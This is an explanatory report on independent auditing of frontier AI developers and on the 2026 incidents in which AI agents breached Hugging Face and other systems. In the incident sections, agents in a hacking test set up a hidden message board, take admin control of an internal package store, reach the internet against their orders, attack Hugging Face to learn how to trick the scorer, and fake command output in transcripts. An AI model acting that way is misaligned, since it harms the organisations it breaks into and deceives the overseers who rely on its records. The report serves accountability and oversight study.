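After three weeks of tests, an auditor at AAL-1 might report no sign that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An auditor at AAL-2 might repeat the company's own tests and confirm that managers followed the release procedure. Auditors at both levels can find mistakes and careless work, but they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Their reports are therefore little help to a reader who suspects the company of lying.

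AAL-3 auditors would catch most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues think that someone who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

They designed AAL-4 for that reader, drawing on the methods countries use to verify arms control treaties. Auditors would have to rule out hidden training runs and copies of a model running without safeguards. This would require records that nobody could alter unnoticed, and chips that prove which software they are running. The TEE.fail attack showed that such proofs are not yet secure. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027, and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

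Cost is a smaller obstacle for a company with Anthropic's revenue. An AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though these estimates are very uncertain.

At the time, they considered AAL-1 the best anyone had achieved. They recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

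### Reviews of compliance

An auditor can also take on a narrower task, which is to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Aidan Homewood and colleagues examine this option in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. A company that wants such a review has to settle six questions:

- Who conducts it?
- What information can the reviewer use?
- How does the reviewer assess compliance?
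- What do outsiders learn about the result?
- How should the findings affect development and release?
- When does the review take place?

For each question, Homewood and colleagues suggest a minimalist approach, a more ambitious one and a comprehensive one. They expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure a company's staff as well as outsiders. Reviews also cost money, create security risks and can damage a company's reputation, though they think methods from other industries could reduce these problems.

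In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a compliance reviewer with access to OpenAI's tests could have judged how well they supported the company's conclusion that the model lacked long-range autonomy. To settle disputes over wording as well, the company and the reviewer need to agree beforehand on who interprets unclear rules.

A company can also comply fully with a weak framework. After Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, for example, a reviewer would have had to judge the company by the looser rule.

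### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what access can add. In a pilot, METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss, though METR thought this unlikely. METR also found that Anthropic had marked its redactions accurately and that the reasons Anthropic gave justified them on balance.

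In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of its questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR disagreed most about how sensitive Anthropic's tests for misalignment were, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested. Someone who had read only the public report could have raised the same objection, but could not have known whether the removed passages answered it.

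In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR criticised the design of Anthropic's staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. Someone reading only a summary of the survey would have struggled to find this error. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

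METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but on different evidence. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's original report alone. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own tests had suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been accurate but would have left out METR's view that Anthropic had not made its case.

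METR published two versions of this review, one covering the report as Anthropic first sent it and one allowing for the changes METR expected. Readers can compare them to see what difference the review made.

METR also reviewed several developers in one exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and supplied private information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, then a public report that included private information only if the companies had approved its release. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than tied to product launches, so it can cover models that a company uses internally but never sells.

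### The promises of September 2026

Reviewers usually arrive with a list of questions and leave when they have answered them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a developer for a period with access to its internal systems.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his pledge in an essay on 12 September. He wrote that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow, and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

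On 18 September, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded assessor. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the planned access as "comparable to an employee's". Assessors would be able to watch models develop during training, follow release decisions and talk directly to staff. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had set standards for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report it, and that it was still working out many of the details.

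President Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The one-page accord included independent evaluation among its four safety measures and encouraged companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in CNBC, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and does not specify how evaluators should work. A company could arguably satisfy it by giving an outside firm one small assignment. Altman's promise was more demanding, because outsiders can compare the "employee-like access" he promised with the access assessors actually get.

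### What OpenAI agreed with its assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and passages from the announcements that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

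| Assessor | What it will examine | Access and contacts | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models and training records; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to | Two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; also, by preliminary agreement, its monitoring system | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that one run | Findings |
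| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance | Findings |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without further detail | Lessons from the work, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI said that all four assessors can publish their findings after the company redacts confidential information.

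Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo can examine the rewards a model received and question partly trained versions of it. Prompting the finished product would not provide this information.

Apollo's contact with OpenAI staff is much more restricted. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but if an unapproved employee gets in touch, it must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such a rule can weaken a review even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 400 relevant employees know about a problem. An assessor who picked 30 people at random would have about an 80% chance of meeting at least one of them. If the company picks the 30, it can leave out all 20, perhaps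 without knowing they had anything to report.

METR's agreement is narrower than METR wanted. In a proposal published in October, METR wrote that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". METR would still set its own priorities within the chosen training run.

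In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors examine. Mother Jones's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but its account of the restrictions largely agrees with Apollo's.

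OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and could ask the company for a statement about anything they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use.

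The agreements fall short of what most people would call "employee-like access", since employees can read messages and talk to colleagues without asking the company's permission each time. Apollo may still see training records that many employees never see. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, its review resembles AAL-2 in length and use of internal records, but AAL-2 auditors would also interview staff in security, policy and product teams and examine how the company makes decisions.

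OpenAI called these agreements a first phase, and Altman's promise had no deadline, so the company could still keep it. Mowshowitz welcomed the four choices but noted that OpenAI had linked them to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. Outsiders can check whether the next agreements add access to internal messages and the freedom to approach any employee.

### Control over what evaluators publish

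Reuters reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions. Both sources said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and stopping evaluators from working at two developers at once.

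Anthropic answered that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. Approving a report is a form of editorial control, so this exception conflicts with what Amodei wrote in September. The exception is especially important if Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator.

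OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It told Reuters that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

It had not allowed this in a recent pilot. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, though they expected more transparency in future. A summary with no blacked-out passages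 may therefore still have had information removed.

Apollo negotiated better terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees said in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can also disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These terms protect OpenAI from rumours while still letting readers know where evidence is missing.

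Even fair redactions can leave readers unable to check the reasoning, as happened with METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Reuters quoted a person with experience of past negotiations as saying that the information companies value most can be what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

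Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, without telling him what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor how AI agents reason.

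Balesni said in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, and he denied doing so. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three fired researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang thought the dismissals signalled to staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

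OpenAI gave its account on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone, including the three researchers, for raising safety concerns. It also said it agreed with the letter that models should remain possible to monitor, and was still committed to embedding outside assessors.

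The two accounts could describe the same events. If Korbak gave METR something that OpenAI considered secret, the company could call that a breach of policy while he saw it as doing his job. Outsiders could judge between the accounts only if they saw the messages, the policy and any instructions he had about dealing with METR. OpenAI said it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

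Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. The company still included METR among its four assessors in November, but with a narrower scope than METR had proposed. The effect on staff is harder to see. CNBC quoted Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may avoid assessors to be safe.

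### Who selects, pays and can end the review

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own evaluators, and Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI also has to approve each member of the research team. This raises the same problem as in Gujarat, where polluting plants chose their auditors. But a developer takes a bigger risk by inviting METR, which has published criticism of Anthropic's evidence, than by inviting a firm with no record of criticising its clients.

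Developers have few experienced evaluators to choose from. METR, for example, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If developers stop evaluators from working at two companies at once, they will reduce the supply further and make it harder to compare companies.

Evaluators differ in how they are paid. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and in August it announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Taking no money from AI companies addresses only part of this criticism, because friends and former colleagues can also influence people.

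Faculty has a more direct conflict, since Anthropic is paying for its work. Anthropic said it was paying because the work was urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand this kind of evaluation, so an unfavourable report could put a large business relationship at risk. A public letter signed by more than 100 researchers on the day of Anthropic's announcement asked that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier developers and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture helps companies and governments adopt AI, and it would help readers to know how much of that work involves Anthropic's products.

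Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Mowshowitz relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its work for OpenAI's researchers looks more like consulting than an audit. Such work can make models safer but may give the public little evidence of whether they are safe.

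When no law requires a review, the developer can also drop a reviewer by not renewing the agreement or by choosing someone else next time. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". In their report on the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood acknowledged that they had taken into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents.

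Brundage and colleagues recommend contracts that specify when a company can restrict or withdraw access, with an independent mediator for disputes. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy group Fathom, wants governments to license evaluators, because evaluators who rely on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". California has passed laws to set up such a system. Licensing alone may not be enough, since the auditors who filed false reports in Gujarat were certified.

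### Questions to ask about an outside review

- **Which models did the reviewer examine, and when?** A review of a company's products may leave out models that only its staff use. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so a good report also states what would make its findings out of date.
- **What did the reviewer ask for and not get?** Apollo plans to list the questions it could not assess. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think that auditors should count this against it, as financial auditors do.
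- **Did the reviewer see the evidence directly?** An employee's description of a monitoring system is weaker evidence than its logs, or than a test in which the reviewer tries to evade it.
- **Could the review have found the problem?** A reviewer who examined one training run can't rule out misbehaviour in another.
- **What exactly does the reviewer agree with?** They may accept the company's conclusion but reject its evidence, as METR did in May.
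- **Did the company see a draft, and what changed?** Companies should have a chance to correct factual errors. Readers can judge the other changes only if the reviewer describes them.
- **Could the reviewer disclose every redaction?** If not, the published version may look more complete than it is.
- **What would the company have had to do after a bad result?** If the agreement leaves that entirely to the company, a critical report may inform the public without delaying a release.

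## How the facts of the 2026 AI agent breaches came out

In 2026, several AI developers found that their agents had got into other organisations' systems. For the attack on Hugging Face, outsiders can compare the developer's account with those of the victim and of investigators who worked inside the company. They can also compare when each event happened, when the developer learned of it, and when the public did.

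Most of the dates in the table come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The Anadolu Agency reported the Anthropic incidents in July.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who told the public first | What changed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents set up an unofficial message board and reach the internet | From May | One team saw signs of both around 26 May | OpenAI staff, at a conference on 5 August | OpenAI gave a full account on 26 August |
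| OpenAI's agents take control of an internal software store | From 26 June | 5 July | OpenAI, in August | |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July | OpenAI corrected its description of the main model on 28 July |
| OpenAI's agents break into more of its own research systems | 19 July | 19 July | OpenAI, in August | OpenAI added that one of the models was related to Astra |
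| Anthropic's models breach three outside organisations | From April | Late July, after a search of its records | Anthropic, on 30 July | Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misalignment |

### From the victim's disclosure to OpenAI's

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know who was responsible and had reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack.

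OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

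OpenAI (2026) wrote in that announcement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face by itself. The August report shows that the alert was about later activity inside OpenAI, six days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own systems.

OpenAI added corrections to the announcement a week later. It had first called the main model "pre-release", which suggested a product about to launch, but now said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used exposed passwords or keys to get into four accounts on four other services. The blogger Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argued that such changes are not a failure if the company dates them, because readers can then see what it knew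 at each stage. OpenAI dated its updates and left the original text below them.

In one update, OpenAI wrote that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. In August it disclosed that a different internal model had regained administrator access to the software store on 19 July. OpenAI said this model was from the same family as the forthcoming Astra but was distinct from it and had different later training. This doesn't contradict the earlier statement, which covered only Hugging Face, but anyone who took that statement as reassurance about other models in Astra's family would have been mistaken.

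### What OpenAI had noticed before the attack

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a code called a flag. The agents worked in sealed-off environments, but they could install software packages from Artifactory, a store OpenAI ran internally. Many agents shared this store, so they could leave messages there for each other.

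An agent in a training run sent the first such message on 12 May, asking others for a file it could not find. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the store as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

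The agents used the store so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. Responders discovered the next day that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents got back on the internet through a different flaw less than two days after the rebuilt store came online.

OpenAI wrote that the message board's existence and significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. Its responders had identified the board about a week earlier. If OpenAI's account is right, some employees knew what the agents were doing, but either the information did not reach the leaders who needed it or those leaders did not understand it. That would be a serious failure to notice, but not concealment, which requires deliberately withholding a known fact.

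Outsiders can't confirm that account from the published documents. They would need the alerts from May and June, the staff messages about them, and the names of the people who approved the restart on 7 July. California might obtain such records through its lawsuit. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and said it was still reviewing how it had handled them.

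Concealment is easier to rule out for the attack on Hugging Face than for the earlier events. OpenAI says it made the connection on 20 July, and it told the public the next day. But its responders knew by 5 July that agents had taken over the software store, and the public heard about this only in August. OpenAI told the store's developer, JFrog, about the flaw on 6 July. Companies normally keep unrepaired flaws quiet to avoid helping attackers, which is a good reason not to publish technical details but a weaker reason for saying nothing about the agents' behaviour. The 21 July announcement described the test environment as "highly isolated" and did not mention the earlier takeover, though OpenAI called its findings preliminary.

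### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on the same day as OpenAI's. The table compares the two.

| Question | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How large was the attack? | Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories | About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack |
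| Which models took part? | Mainly an internal research model, with some activity by GPT-5.6 Sol | The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents and Sol for about 5% |
| Why did they attack Hugging Face? | To find or steal solutions to the test | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it |
| Did they falsify records? | They tried, but OpenAI saw no effect on the logs that its graders and monitors use | About 7% of the transcripts contained faked output, all in small experiments |
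| Would the usual safeguards have helped? | Yes, according to tests OpenAI ran afterwards | Not investigated, though the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions |

OpenAI's report and the one by Wijk and colleagues agree on the dates of the attack and which models took part. This is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be, because Wijk and colleagues used data that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI drew on their findings for its own report. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

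Hugging Face's records provide a better check on the break-in itself, because they come from the victim's systems. According to Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents entered its production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. OpenAI gives the same dates, but the two accounts aren't fully independent, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem. Hugging Face also couldn't see what the agents had written while planning the attack.

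The investigators reached a different conclusion about the motive because they had those written plans. Within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so they did not just submit the answers. OpenAI's scorer in fact made no such check. Some agents did look for solutions at Hugging Face, so OpenAI's explanation is partly right, but it leaves out what the investigators considered the main reason. A developer that thought its agents wanted the answers might just hide the answers better, which would not have stopped agents that already had them.

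The accounts of falsified records are harder to reconcile. Agents found a way to run one command while appearing to run another, and the false output appeared in transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. OpenAI may have meant that its graders and monitors use a separate log, or that no agent managed to change a log after the fact. The investigators also found no case where an agent succeeded in changing a log afterward, though they could not rule it out. An outsider would need to know which log OpenAI's monitors read.

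The journalist Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report did not include the instructions that the agents received. OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment. Wijk and colleagues did not print the instructions in full either, but they reported that agents had clear orders to use only the specified flaw. The agents' reasoning also shows that many recognised the attack as outside their task.

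### How more data changed the findings

The investigation was supposed to last two days. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity.

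OpenAI then invited the investigators back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first set. This time they could match 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their data. This means the share of all messages on the main message board that they could match is very likely above 95%, but the test didn't cover the other places where agents communicated. They discovered the faked output only at this stage. If they had stopped after two days, they would have published a less accurate report without being dishonest.

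OpenAI deserves credit for extending the access, but it also set the limits. Three investigators spent six days at the company. They could interview staff and request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or put questions to the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the attack. The agreement covered seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. It excluded:

- whether the attack was part of a broader pattern;
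- how the behaviour arose during training;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs worked.

These exclusions cover most of what an outsider would want to know before relying on OpenAI's next safety claim. For example, OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but outsiders have only the company's word for this.

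The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a Hugging Face repository under a misleading description. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed. Having another developer's model check a sample of Sol's work would have reduced this risk.

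OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It limited the investigators to 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report, so they paraphrased some of the rest. They were allowed to say publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they said it had not, except where the report noted a removal. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring that summer included no such assurance.

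### Anthropic, the Medicare portal and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic had apparently not noticed the first breach for about three months. This is ignorance rather than concealment, but it also means that Anthropic's monitoring had missed real break-ins.

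OpenAI knew about a case involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, for some time before it notified the Australian government. A hearing followed in October. Such a delay can be innocent, because a company may need time to work out whose system its agents reached and what they did there. To judge the delay, outsiders would need to know when staff first identified the portal and when someone decided to notify the government. Until OpenAI told it, the government had no reason to search its own records for the agents' activity.

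Google confirmed an incident after the press had reported it, so outsiders can infer little about whether the company would have disclosed it voluntarily. Google might have been preparing an announcement or hoping that nobody would find out. Only internal documents written before the press contacted the company could show which.

### Whether earlier safety documents gave any warning

Someone who followed AI safety research could have predicted this type of behaviour before July. ExploitGym says that some of its tasks may be impossible, and a persistent agent with an impossible task has a strong incentive to cheat. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. A careful reader might therefore have asked OpenAI how it would stop an agent that tried to escape during a hacking test.

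That reader could not have known that agents had already reached the internet in May, because only OpenAI's internal records showed it. Anthropic's earlier safety documents could hardly have mentioned its three breaches either, since the company had not yet found them. Anthropic may have been sincere when it assessed misalignment risk as "very low", a rating it later raised, but it was relying on an incomplete record of what its models had done.

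The Medicare and Google cases would also have been hard to foresee from published documents. A system card comes out with the model, so it can't list break-ins that happen later. Even a reader who correctly concluded that the model might misbehave would not have learned which organisation it had reached.

### Evidence of candour and evidence of pressure

OpenAI published much that it could have withheld, including the message board in May and the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. Hugging Face could not have known about either. Both embarrass OpenAI, and a company that wanted only to limit the damage would probably have left them out. OpenAI also gave its investigators unredacted transcripts and invited them back after they found that the first set was incomplete.

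OpenAI's original admission is weaker evidence of candour, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach and might soon have identified OpenAI from the server name it had found. Admitting responsibility within a day was still better than waiting, especially for other organisations that needed to check their systems.

Anthropic's decision to search for incidents and publish what it found is some evidence of good faith, because it could have avoided looking. But Anthropic had good reason to expect questions after OpenAI's announcement, and disclosing its own incidents soon after a rival's larger one may have drawn less criticism than disclosing them alone.

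In each of these cases, a victim, a competitor or a journalist helped bring out the facts. Developers may also disclose incidents without prompting, and those disclosures may get less attention because nobody disputes them. Even so, the pattern is a reason to ask what a developer would have published if nobody else had known about the incident.

### Why the known incidents do not give a rate

An incident becomes public only if someone notices it and discloses it. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents in a year, notices 20 and publishes 10, while another has 20, notices 18 and publishes 16. The second developer looks worse, although it had a fifth as many incidents. A rise in disclosures can also mislead, because it may reflect a more thorough search rather than more incidents. Anthropic's incidents had been happening since April but became public in July because the company went looking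 for them.

People also count incidents differently. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, as 700 if each misbehaving agent is counted separately, or as thousands if each unauthorised action is. Readers can compare California's count of at least 80 incidents at OpenAI with another developer's number only if both use the same definition of an incident.

To calculate a rate, outsiders would also need to know how many agents had the chance to misbehave. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests, but the company redacted more exact figures. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers would be 3.5% of them. That rate would apply only to a hacking test with some safeguards off and many very difficult tasks, so it would not predict how often a customer's agent breaks into something.

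The agents also influenced each other. After one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. The 700 cases are therefore not independent decisions, and another run of the same test might have produced no attack if that agent had failed.

The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Outsiders could calculate a usable incident rate from these logs if developers agreed on what counts as an incident, recorded how many agents they had run and let someone independent check for missed cases.
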